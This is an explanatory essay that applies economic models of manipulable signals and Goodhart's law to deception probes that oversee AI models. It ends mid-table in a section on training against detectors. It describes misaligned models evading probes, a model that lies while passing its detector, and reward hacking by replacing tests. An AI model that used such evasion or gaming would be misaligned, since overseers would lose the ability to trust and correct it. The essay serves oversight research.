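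The founders never inflate their reports at full intensity. If the investor expected them to, she would stop learning from the reports, and the founders would have no reason to keep paying to inflate them. In the deployment example, the same reasoning ruled out an equilibrium in which every misaligned model evades the probe.

#### Good results just before the end

The performance that an outsider should expect, as a fraction of a good startup's, is

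1 − p + p × a

Greater suspicion can raise expected performance because founders respond to it by inflating more. If their behaviour stayed the same, expected performance would fall. If p rises from 40% to 55% while the intensity of inflation rises from 0.2 to 0.7 (numbers invented for illustration), expected performance rises from 68% to about 84%. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that, when founders are patient enough to inflate and the investor can leave often enough, expected performance first falls as suspicion grows, then climbs to a local peak exactly at her cutoff.

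They suggest that this might help explain companies such as Theranos, WeWork and Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain. Luckin reported a 470% rise in items sold for the third quarter of 2019. Its share price fell by 75% the following April, after it was suspected of fabricating sales data and then admitted it. A few famous collapses that fit the pattern are weak evidence for it, since there may be many others that don't fit.

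The pattern can appear in probe readings only if something on the inspected side responds to the overseer's suspicion. A model with fixed weights can't respond unless it has some information about what she thinks. But a developer could produce the pattern even if the model has no such information, by retraining a system against the probe whenever its readings came close to the limit. Manipulation would then be heaviest in the systems nearest to rejection.

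#### Why a clearer signal can teach less

Ekmekci and colleagues measure transparency by the signal-to-noise ratio ψ, which is the growth rate of a good startup's performance divided by the size of the noise. How quickly the investor's belief changes depends on

ψ × (1 − a)

A clearer signal raises ψ, which speeds up learning, but it also exposes founders who don't inflate, so they inflate more and 1 − a shrinks. Whether she is better off depends on how quickly she can act on what she learns.

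Consider reports with almost no noise. Founders who inflate and keep their funding receive a steady benefit u. Founders who don't inflate also save the cost c, but the investor identifies them almost immediately, and the benefits last only until her next opportunity to leave. If those opportunities arrive at rate λ and the founders discount the future at rate r, the two choices are worth

u and (u + c) × r / (r + λ)

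The founders gain more by inflating than by reporting honestly when λ, the rate at which the investor gets opportunities to leave, is greater than r × c/u. With u and c both equal to 1 and r = 0.5, honest reporting is worth 0.4 when λ is 2, compared with 1 for inflating. When λ is 0.1, honest reporting is worth about 1.67, so the founders have much less reason to inflate.

When λ is above that threshold, the investor's payoff approaches what she would get with no reports at all as the noise disappears. Pure noise gives her the same payoff, so some intermediate level of transparency is better than either extreme. She still learns something from very clear reports, but never enough to improve her decision. Similarly, in the deployment example, a pass lowered the risk to exactly the level at which the overseer was indifferent. When λ is below the threshold, the investor eventually learns almost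 everything as reports become clearer. Slower decisions can therefore help her by weakening the founders' reason to cheat.

Patience matters for a similar reason. If the investor and the founders both become extremely patient at comparable rates, she again learns nothing that improves her payoff. She loses less by waiting for more evidence, but the founders care so much about continuing the relationship that they inflate at nearly full intensity. If only the investor becomes more patient, she learns almost everything. Ekmekci and colleagues attribute the bad outcome to her inability to promise that she won't use later evidence against the founders. They mention deadlines, grace periods, extra screening and very large fines as possible remedies. The first two require her to fix part of her decision rule in advance.

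An AI overseer could easily face the case where transparency backfires. She can run a probe on thousands of prompts, which averages out much of the noise, and she may be able to shut a model down within minutes. A misaligned model whose goals depend on staying deployed for a long time would resemble the patient founders.

This result isn't a good argument for using worse probes, because the model keeps the cost c fixed as the signal gets clearer and assumes that full mimicry is always possible. Reading more layers of a network, or testing it on more kinds of prompt, might raise c as well as reduce the noise. If c rises enough, the result no longer applies. The result is mainly useful as a warning against judging a new probe by its accuracy on models that had no reason to evade it.

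### Does the overseer know what manipulation costs?

The employer and the investor avoid being systematically misled because each can predict the amount of manipulation. Predicting it requires knowing, among other things, what the manipulator gives up by manipulating. The assumption that an overseer knows this carries over least well to AI.

In Holmström's model, an employer who underestimates manipulation overestimates the worker's talent. Suppose the worker's effort costs a²/8, a quarter of what the employer believes, and both variances are still 1. She expects effort of 0.5, but he chooses 2. She subtracts 0.5 from his output and halves the rest, so her estimate is too high by 0.75 on average, or three-quarters of a standard deviation of talent. If she instead overestimates manipulation by the same amount, her estimates are too low by 0.75, and she turns away good workers. An overseer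 who became too suspicious of a probe would likewise reject aligned models.

Being unsure how hard manipulation is does less harm than being wrong about it. If the employer knows how the difficulty varies between workers, she can subtract the average effort and treat the differences as extra noise. In this situation, which Frankel and Kartik describe, she loses information but isn't fooled on average. She is fooled if the true difficulty lies outside the range she considered, or if she misjudges how common easy manipulation is.

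Employers and investors can learn about these costs from long experience with similar people, but an overseer may be dealing with the first model of its kind. She could train a copy to evade the probe and measure how much capability or reward it loses. The result would be only an upper bound on the loss that evasion requires, since another training run might find a way to do it with a smaller loss. Failing to find an evasion would be weaker evidence still, because it might only mean she hadn't searched long enough.

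Some probes are also much harder to evade than others. A change of writing style defeated some of Kumar's probes, while the models that Ji-An and colleagues studied could shift their activations only slightly along some directions. Keeping the detector secret might make evasion harder, but how much harder depends on how well the secret is kept.

Whether an overseer can correct for manipulation also depends on how its difficulty grows with the amount of manipulation. In Holmström's model, the first unit of effort is almost no burden to the worker and each further unit is a greater one, so the employer can subtract a moderate, predictable amount. A way to evade a probe may instead be hard to find but almost effortless to use, in which case an AI's score will either stay where it was or shift a long way. Subtracting the average shift would then be wrong for nearly every AI.

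Another assumption is that manipulation changes only the signal. Training against a probe may also remove some of the deception, so an overseer who treats the whole change in the score as manipulation could penalise a real improvement.

The difficulty of manipulating a probe probably changes from one generation of models to the next. If more capable models are better at controlling what a probe reads, an estimate from an older model will overstate the difficulty for a newer one. An overseer who relied on that estimate would correct too little, like the employer who subtracted 0.5 when the actual shift was 2.

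## How much weight should a manipulable reading get?

The more an overseer's decision depends on a probe score, the more a misaligned model gains by manipulating the score. She can weaken that incentive by relying on the score less, but then she uses less of the information it still contains. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik show that she should give the score less than the weight that best fits her data. To do that, she must be able to commit to a rule in advance and keep to it when a different choice later looks better.

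### A rule that fits its own data

The designer in their model sees a score x, for which higher can mean more aligned, and chooses a response y, such as how much autonomy to give a model. She wants y to match η, the score the model would get without manipulation. Her rule is linear:

y = βx + β₀

The weight β determines how strongly she responds to the score, and β₀ corrects the average. Models game the score more when it has more weight, so

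x = η + mβγ

where γ is gaming ability, as before, and m is how manipulable the score is.

A designer who has seen only unmanipulated scores sets the weight β to 1, because without manipulation the score x equals η. Once models start gaming the score, a new regression of η on x gives a smaller weight, assuming she can later learn η for some models. She adopts that weight, gaming falls, and the next regression gives a different weight again. If this process settles, it does so at a fixed point, a weight that is optimal given the behaviour it induces.

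In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, the fixed point is 0.7 but the best weight is 0.6. At 0.6 there is less gaming, so the score is more reliable and a regression would give a weight of 0.75. The designer has to stay at 0.6 anyway, because raising the weight would bring the gaming back.

Those figures are roughly what the model gives when η and γ are uncorrelated, both have variance 1, and m = 1. The regression weight is then 1/(1 + β²), so the fixed point solves β = 1/(1 + β²), which gives β ≈ 0.68. The designer's average squared error has two parts, because gaming destroys some information and she may give the remaining information the wrong weight.

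| Weight β | Error from lost information | Error from wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best with commitment) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (expect no gaming) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The proof starts from the fixed point, where the error from wrong weighting is at its minimum of zero. Lowering β slightly from there adds very little error, while the information loss falls at a steady rate. Lowering β by 0.01 reduces the information loss by about 0.006 and adds only 0.0004 of weighting error. Lowering it by 0.1 reduces the loss by about ten times as much but adds about ninety times as much error, so the designer should lower β only slightly.

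When η and γ are uncorrelated, the best weight is at most about 21% below the fixed point. In the example, commitment reduces the total error by only 9%. Commitment helps more when less aligned models are better at gaming. With a correlation of −0.5 and everything else unchanged, the fixed point is 0.76, the best weight is 0.56, and the error falls by 19%.

### Committing to deploy fewer passes

The overseer in the running example makes a yes-or-no decision, so she gives the probe less weight by deploying only some of the models that pass. Evasion raises a misaligned model's chance of passing by 0.85 but lowers its utility by 0.34. The model no longer gains from evasion once she deploys less than 0.34/0.85 = 40% of the models that pass. Frankel and Kartik reach a similar answer in a setting with two possible actions, where the best rule makes the reward for the better-looking action no larger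 than the utility lost by faking it.

Suppose she commits to deploying just under 40% of the models that pass, chosen at random. No misaligned model then evades, so 855 aligned models and 10 misaligned ones pass, and she deploys about 342 of the aligned models and 4 of the misaligned ones. If each deployed aligned model is worth 1 and each deployed misaligned one −19, the total is about 266 per thousand candidates.

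| | Passes deployed | Aligned models deployed | Misaligned models deployed | Value per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 40% | 342 | 18 | 0 |
| Commitment | just under 40% | 342 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Manipulation impossible | 100% | 855 | 10 | 0.665 |

She deploys almost the same share of passing models as she would without commitment. All of her gain comes from the misaligned models that no longer evade.

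Commitment also lets her benefit sooner from a more robust probe. Doubling the cost of evasion to 0.68 did not raise her payoff in the uncommitted equilibrium, but with commitment it lets her deploy 80% of the candidates that pass, which doubles her payoff to 0.53 per candidate.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes rules in which people see the outcome of the random draw before they respond from rules in which they know only the probabilities. The overseer needs the second kind, because a misaligned model that knew it would be among the 40% favored by the draw would have good reason to evade.

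#### The temptation after a pass

Once the probe has run, the overseer would rather break her rule and deploy every model that passes. Nobody has evaded, so a model that passes has only a 1.2% chance of being misaligned, and deploying it is worth 0.77 on average. She has promised to refuse about 519 such models per thousand candidates, worth roughly 400 in total. Refusing them now can't deter evasion, because the inspected side has already chosen not to evade. But if the inspected side expects her to break the rule, evasion becomes worthwhile again and she loses her advantage.

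*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that this problem is general, at least when people have a single feature to manipulate. Whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the decision-maker can do even better by abandoning the random rule after people have responded to it.

The rule also deters evasion only if the model or training process responds to it. If a training penalty on the probe's score causes the evasion, a release policy doesn't change that penalty. The nearest equivalent in training is to give the probe less weight in the reward.

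### What could make the rule credible?

A developer under commercial pressure would face this temptation at every release. One reason to resist is that breaking the rule once could make it useless for later models. If so, the developer gets 665 from the current batch and nothing afterwards, compared with 266 from every batch if it keeps the rule. Keeping the rule is better if the developer values each batch at more than 60% of the one before. A company that expected its next release to decide a race with its rivals would probably not be that patient.

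Reputation is also a weak safeguard when outsiders can't check the draw. Someone who sees a single release can't tell whether the model won the lottery or the company skipped it. A developer could also technically obey the rule by slightly retraining each refused model and entering it again. Two draws would raise a passing model's chance of deployment from 40% to 64%, which is more than enough to make evasion worthwhile.

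Competition makes it harder to underweight a manipulable reading. Frankel and Kartik expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point, since a bank that underuses credit data loses out to banks that don't. Braverman and Garg argue that a single college has little influence on how hard applicants prepare, so it gains little from its own restraint. AI developers are in a somewhat better position, because each trains its own models and would keep most of the benefit of deterring evasion. But a developer that held back good models would still lose business to rivals that didn't, which is an argument for a regulator to impose the rule on everyone.

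A more promising approach is to hide from the overseer the result she would be tempted to act on. *Scoring Strategic Agents* studies an intermediary who collects the data, commits to a scoring rule and passes on only the score. The receiver then makes whatever decision looks best to her, but she can't undo the intermediary's weighting because she never sees the separate measurements.

The same idea works well in the running example. Suppose an outside laboratory runs the probe, approves just under 40% of passes at random, and reports every other model as "not approved". The "not approved" group contains about 558 aligned models and 96 misaligned ones, a risk of nearly 15%. The overseer chooses to refuse them all because deploying is worthwhile only when the risk is below 5%. She gets the full 0.27 per candidate without being tempted to deploy more models.

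Braverman and Garg likewise think it is easier to commit to a noisier signal than to ignore relevant information later. The arrangement suits a regulator or a customer better than an AI developer, which has its own model's activations and could run a probe itself. It also moves the problem of commitment to the laboratory, which might bend its rule if the developer were paying it.

### Other ways to allow for gaming

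Computer scientists study similar problems under the name strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), a "jury" commits to a classifier, and a "contestant" who knows the classifier then changes his features, at some cost, to get a better result. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding the jury's best classifier is intractable in general, although *Strategic Classification* shows how to get arbitrarily close to it for a natural class of cost functions.

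Sometimes the best response to gaming is a stricter threshold. In an example from Braverman and Garg, scores run from 1 to 100, people with at least 50 are qualified, and raising a score is worthwhile only if acceptance takes fewer than three extra points. If the threshold is 52, people at 50 and 51 raise their scores to meet it and nobody below 50 does, so exactly the qualified people are accepted. This works because raising a score is equally hard for everyone and qualified people start closer to the threshold. An overseer can't assume either condition holds for AI models, since a misaligned model may be good at raising its score and an aligned one may have no way to do it.

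Another option is to choose at random between classifiers. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) point out that the best random choice is never worse than the best single classifier, because the learner can put all the probability on one. They argue that it is strictly better when even the best classifier makes mistakes and two equally good ones require different manipulations, because people then have to guess which one to game. Their proof treats gaming as the worst case for the learner, which fits misaligned models evading a probe better than it fits qualified students who also prepare for a test. For an overseer with several probes, the important condition is that no single change evades them all.

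#### Measuring what is hard to fake

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, estimate how hard each behaviour is to fake and build that difficulty into the decision rule. They tested the method on 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded their phone use. They paid participants to change particular behaviours, such as the number of calls they made in a week. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming.

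Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Revealing the decision rule reduced the performance of standard methods by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the new method.

The usual alternative is to retrain a model whenever people learn to game it. Björkegren and colleagues tested this in a simulation they chose to show how standard methods can fail. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 before people responded and 3,961 afterwards. One round of retraining reduced the error to 626, and a thousand rounds reduced it to 1.96. Their method reached 1.94 without retraining. When they gave it manipulation costs twice as high as the true ones and left out how the behaviours interact, its error rose to 10.8, still far below the ordinary regression's 3,961.

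An overseer could similarly estimate how hard each of her probes is to evade by training a copy of a model to evade it, though these estimates would again be only upper bounds. The participants in Kenya were responding to modest payments over a short period, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of how well a probe would withstand long training.

#### Combining readings

When some measurements are easier to fake than others, the overseer can shift weight between them. The best rule in *Scoring Strategic Agents* gives some measurements less weight than a straightforward prediction would, to discourage distortion. It gives others more weight so that the score stays correct on average.

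Suppose probe A is perfectly accurate until models game it, as in the earlier example, and probe B can't be gamed but has random noise of variance 1.

| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect no gaming | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed point | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Best with commitment | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Adding B reduces the error under commitment from 0.29 to 0.19, a larger reduction than commitment achieves by itself. The overseer would discard B as redundant if she compared the probes on models with no reason to game them. The benefit depends on B being hard to game, and would shrink if a change in a model's activations that moved the other probe's score also moved B's.

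### The cost of rejecting good models

The 40% rule rejects 558 of 900 aligned models and deploys 342, the same numbers as when the developer makes no commitment. She could object that good models are expensive to make and that the rule keeps out far fewer misaligned models than aligned ones, but she could safely deploy 855 aligned models only if nobody could manipulate the probe.

The developer may not have to reject any passing model outright. If a model's benefits and harms are both proportional to how widely the developer deploys it, releasing every passing model to 40% of users is worth the same on average as releasing a randomly chosen 40% of passing models to everyone. Both policies give a misaligned model the same reason not to evade, and outsiders can check a deployment limit more easily than a lottery. The two policies are no longer equivalent if a misaligned model could do most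 of its damage from a small deployment.

With a lower starting risk, the rule wastes few good models but becomes much harder to defend. If only 3% of candidates are misaligned, the best committed rule has the developer deploy every model that passes and just over 60% of those the probe flags, because a smaller penalty for being flagged removes the reason to evade. This raises the value per candidate from 0.40 to about 0.59. But each of those flagged models has a 36% chance of being misaligned, and a developer would probably struggle to explain to the public why it released one.

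Commitment is also risky if the overseer misjudges the cost of evasion. If that cost is really 0.30, every misaligned model evades at a deployment rate just under 40%, and an overseer who keeps to her rule loses about 380 per thousand candidates. If she had committed to 35%, she would have deterred evasion even at that lower cost, and her payoff would have been 233 rather than the 266 she hoped for.

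## What does Goodhart's law predict for a detector under optimisation?

The overseer in the last two sections could predict how much gaming would occur because she knew, at least roughly, how hard gaming was. Goodhart's law is looser and doesn't require that knowledge. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

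Goodhart's law predicts that a probe will become worse at separating honest replies from deceptive ones once a developer trains a model to keep the probe's score low. It does not predict whether this training makes the model more or less honest.

### Four ways to break a detector

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can destroy the relationship between a measure and the goal it stands for: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. One detector can suffer from several at once.

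Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a developer has a model write twenty replies to each question and sends the user the one that a deception probe rates most honest. That reply is probably more honest than average, but the probe's errors also helped it win. If honesty and the probe's error are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the winner looks about 2.6 standard deviations more honest than average but is only about 1.3 more honest. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a Bayesian estimate removes this predictable overestimate, much as Holmström's employer discounts an unusually good result. The developer often still chooses the same reply, though, because the probe's score is the only evidence available.

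In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes cases into a region where the measure was never accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A probe can fail similarly on a new kind of lie. *Did you lie?* (2026), an evaluation of lie detectors, found that they can do much worse when a model learned to lie in training than when it was prompted to lie. The researchers didn't train any model against the detectors, so evasion can't explain the drop. Unfamiliar data can also cause false alarms. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found that a mismatch between the detector's training data and the data it later judged could push false positives to impractical levels.

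Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with the goal but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. If the lies in a probe's training data are vaguer than the honest replies, the probe may partly be detecting vagueness. Training a model to write more precisely would then lower the probe's score without stopping the model from lying.

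Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Its best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a story in which British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A training penalty on a probe's score creates a similar incentive, since it rewards low scores however the model achieves them. An agent can also leave the detector unchanged and misbehave only where the detector misses it, so an overseer who keeps the low-scoring cases also keeps that misbehaviour.

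The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" doesn't feel like what the original law was about. Both objections have some force for probes. "Adversarial" covers both selection by training and deliberate evasion, which call for different responses. In the "regressional" case, luck in selection makes the developer expect too much, but the probe is just as accurate on new replies as it was before.

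Demski and Garrabrant expect the mechanisms to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Good results under weak optimisation are therefore limited evidence about strong optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how models over-optimise an imperfect reward, warns that its curves may stop holding once models can manipulate the measure.

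### Rare, large errors

Part of the law has a precise mathematical form. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They then ask what happens to G as one keeps a smaller and smaller share of cases, those with the highest M. (For a deception probe, a high M means a low probe score.) The answer depends largely on the tails of the two distributions, which describe how often the goal and the error take extreme values.

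In a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, extreme values are so rare that a very high M usually comes from a fairly good case with a fairly large error. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, so a very high M usually comes from an ordinary case with an enormous error.

A simplified example shows how suddenly this can matter. Suppose alignment is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measure is exact except in one case per thousand, chosen at random, where it reads at least 20 points too high.

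| Share of cases kept | Average alignment, exact measure | Average alignment, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 0 |

An overseer who tested this measure by keeping the top 10% of cases would see almost no sign of trouble. If she kept only the top 0.1%, every case would be an error, and she would do no better than choosing at random.

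El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall when the goal is bounded and the error has a heavy tail. They suggest that if such a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Few detectors are likely to reach that correlation, but the requirement applies only when the error has a heavy tail.

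#### Weak, strong and benign forms

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify the outcomes by what happens as selection becomes extreme.

| Form | What happens to the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches its maximum, and the measure stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, but the measure stops being informative | Normal goal and normal error |
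| Weak | Stalls below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest for the worst cases |

The definitions of "weak" and "strong" vary. In the 2024 paper, "weak" means that further optimisation is useless and "strong" means that it is harmful, so the rise and fall described above is strong by that paper's definitions but weak by the table's.

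A decline in a detector's accuracy is not enough to show that training went wrong, because it may be the benign form of Goodhart's law. In that form, optimisation has worked so well that nearly all the remaining cases are good. The differences between their scores are then mostly noise, so the measure loses its value.

In the table's strong case, the error depends on the goal. An overseer has reason to worry about this case because misaligned models gain the most from errors in their favour. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the goal can get worse without limit in this case, even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so tail weight is no longer a reliable guide when the error depends on the goal. Their analysis also does not cover adversaries.

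#### Training with a leash

Those results concern selection, but developers usually train a model with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They measure drift by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely when the reward's error is heavy-tailed.

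A model can raise its average reward while staying close to the original model by very occasionally producing an output that is far overrated. Suppose the original model produces outputs overrated by more than t points with probability 1/t³. If training raises the probability of outputs overrated by more than 1,000 points to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by at least 1 point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If it instead raises the probability of outputs overrated by more than a million points to one in a million, the average reward still rises by at least 1 point, and the divergence is about 0.00003. The model's other outputs barely change, so its real quality stays about the same.

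If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty can instead raise real quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, and found that their rewards looked light-tailed. This is mildly encouraging, but the tests covered only two models, and neither was a deception detector.

They also doubt that real errors are independent of quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, and the reward is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero. Extreme selection still picks middling outputs, because only they can have a large error. (Kwa and colleagues put the resulting average quality at 0, although their assumptions give 1, the top of the middling range. Either way, it stops improving.)

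A probe's score lies between 0 and 1, which rules out enormous errors, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome. But a lie that the probe misses can still get the best possible score, and if lying also earns more task reward than honesty, optimisation will favour lying.

#### Where is the breaking point?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) regard the strong form as the plausible default, because the more favourable outcomes need narrow conditions. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes more cautiously from the same four mechanisms that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. The cautious reading seems better supported for detectors, because the theorems give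 very different results under different assumptions about the errors, and an overseer will seldom know which assumptions her detector satisfies.

A measure that eventually fails can be useful before then. Under what *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls "Goldilocks' Law", a proxy that would lead a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe can still improve outcomes if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

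Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization, which deliberately limits optimisation. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a distribution the designer trusts, rather than taking the highest-scoring option. If the average error in that distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for the top 10% and 1 for the top 1%. Someone still has to choose f, and lowering it seems to improve performance until the method fails.

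### Comparing the two changes

To find out whether a detector degrades faster than the model improves, an overseer needs to put both changes on one scale. The undetected rate does this:

undetected rate = rate of bad behaviour × miss rate

Training helps on this measure only if it reduces bad behaviour by a larger factor than it raises the miss rate. Suppose a model behaves badly in 20% of cases, a detector catches 90% of those cases, and training against the detector cuts bad behaviour to 5%.

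| | Bad behaviour | Detection | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 90% | 2.0% |
| After, detection falls to 70% | 5% | 70% | 1.5% |
| After, detection falls to 60% | 5% | 60% | 2.0% |
| After, detection falls to 50% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

The break-even point is 60% detection. In the last row, bad behaviour has fallen to a quarter of its old level, but the miss rate has risen fivefold, from 10% to 50%, so more bad behaviour goes undetected than before.

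The better a detector is before training, the larger the factor by which its miss rate can grow. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so one that starts at 10% can rise at most tenfold, while one that starts at 50% can only double. If training cut bad behaviour in the example from 20% to below 2%, less of it would go undetected than before, even if the detector stopped working.

The formula has to use the miss rate after training. Hollinsworth and colleagues set a detector to catch 99% of lies and report undetected deception rates of 34% for their smallest model and 14% for their largest. If the detector had still missed only 1% of lies after training, the undetected rate could not have exceeded 1%.

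The test also assumes that catching bad behaviour makes it harmless. If flagged cases still do even 4% as much harm as undetected ones, perhaps because the overseer responds too late, training reduces total harm in the last row as well, because it has removed so many flagged cases. If nobody will run the detector after deployment, the relevant figure is the total rate of bad behaviour, which has fallen from 20% to 5%.

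### Behaviour, accuracy and knowledge

The model's behaviour, the detector's accuracy and the overseer's knowledge can change in different directions. In the 50% case, behaviour improved and accuracy fell. The effect on the overseer's knowledge depends on whether she noticed the drop in accuracy.

If the detector also flags 5% of good cases both before and after training, the share of all cases it flags falls from 22% to 7.25%. Several explanations fit that drop equally well.

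| Explanation | Bad behaviour | Detection | Flagged | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the behaviour changed | 2.6% | 90% | 7.25% | 0.3% |
| Both changed | 5% | 50% | 7.25% | 2.5% |
| Only the detector's accuracy changed | 20% | 16% | 7.25% | 16.8% |

An overseer who assumes that the detector still catches 90% will believe the top row. If the middle row is correct, the model has improved, but the undetected rate is more than nine times what she thinks. She would know more if she used a less accurate detector but had measured its current accuracy.

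### What the undetected rate leaves out

The formula gives every miss the same weight, however serious. If training cuts the undetected rate from 2% to 1% but each remaining case does three times as much damage, total harm rises by half. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model in which this could happen. The AI can adjust the quality of its outputs, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme each exploit is. When KL divergence is capped, pushing the reward higher makes the exploits more extreme, while either their frequency or the quality of the other outputs falls.

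An average miss rate also doesn't show whether the misses are correlated. If a detector misses half of all bad cases and a model misbehaves ten times, the chance that all ten go unnoticed is about one in a thousand when the misses are independent. If the detector instead always catches half of all such models and never catches the rest, the chance is 50%, even though the average miss rate is the same. A second detector adds little if it misses the same cases as the first. Correlated errors matter in training too, because they give the model a pattern to learn. Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with random errors worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

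The formula also doesn't account for how much useful work the model stops doing as a result of training. A penalty that is triggered by honest work may teach a model to do less of it, and a model can reach an undetected rate of zero by refusing every task.

Goodhart's law predicts that the miss rate will tend to rise, but not how large that rise will be relative to the fall in bad behaviour, and this ratio determines which side of the break-even point a training run lands on. The ratio depends on whether training more easily reaches the changes that remove the behaviour or those that hide it, which can differ between detectors. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports both honest and deceptive outcomes from training against deception detectors. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of AI-written code, 1.5% of the solutions that passed the tests were cheating when one detector supplied the penalty, compared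 with 46% under another at the same stage of training. By then the second detector had an AUROC below 0.2, so it usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than cheating ones.

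## What happened when models were trained against detectors?

Researchers in three recent studies trained language models against detectors and measured the effect on both. Some models almost stopped misbehaving, but one lied in 93% of its replies and passed the detector nearly every time. Much of this difference depends on whether the detector's errors followed a pattern that the model could learn during training, and on how the researchers used the detector's output.

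Such experiments have critics, but Neel Nanda, who co-wrote one of the studies, argues in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* that not doing this research would be a mistake. He doesn't know, however, whether using the method on the most advanced models would do more good than harm.

### The three experiments

Wong and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on three tasks that each had a loophole. In the coding task, the model could replace the tests that checked its program. In the medical task, it earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the biography task, it could score well by making up detailed facts. The model wrote 16 answers for each prompt.

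Each version ran ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. Without a detector, the model ended up cheating in all ten coding runs. The detectors were a probe, trained on unrelated examples of deception, and a judge, a larger language model that reads and rates the answer.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a developer who relies on cheap human labellers. These labellers prefer a convincing lie to the truth, but a detector sends suspicious replies to a more careful reviewer. Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers and built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. They mostly trained Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized Meta model, with a linear probe as the detector.

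Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to reply less offensively to toxic online comments. Ordinary text classifiers already detect toxicity well, so this was a proof of concept for using probe-based training on behaviour that is harder to detect in the text.

### When does cheating pay?

Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by taking the true labels of the answers and flipping enough of them at random to reduce accuracy to 90% or 70%. These detectors matched or beat real ones of equal or higher accuracy, and did well both at preventing cheating and at helping the model learn to code.

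The rewards partly explain this. In the coding task, an answer earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flag from the detector costs 3. A successful cheat always passes, so against a 90% accurate detector it earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

When cheating began to spread, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. An honest attempt therefore earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 on average, minus 0.3 for false alarms, or 1.25, which is more than a cheating attempt earns.

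Wong and colleagues give this calculation only for the 90% detector. The table extends it to the others, using the real detectors' error rates on a test set before training.

| Detector | Cheats caught | False alarms | Reward for cheating | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
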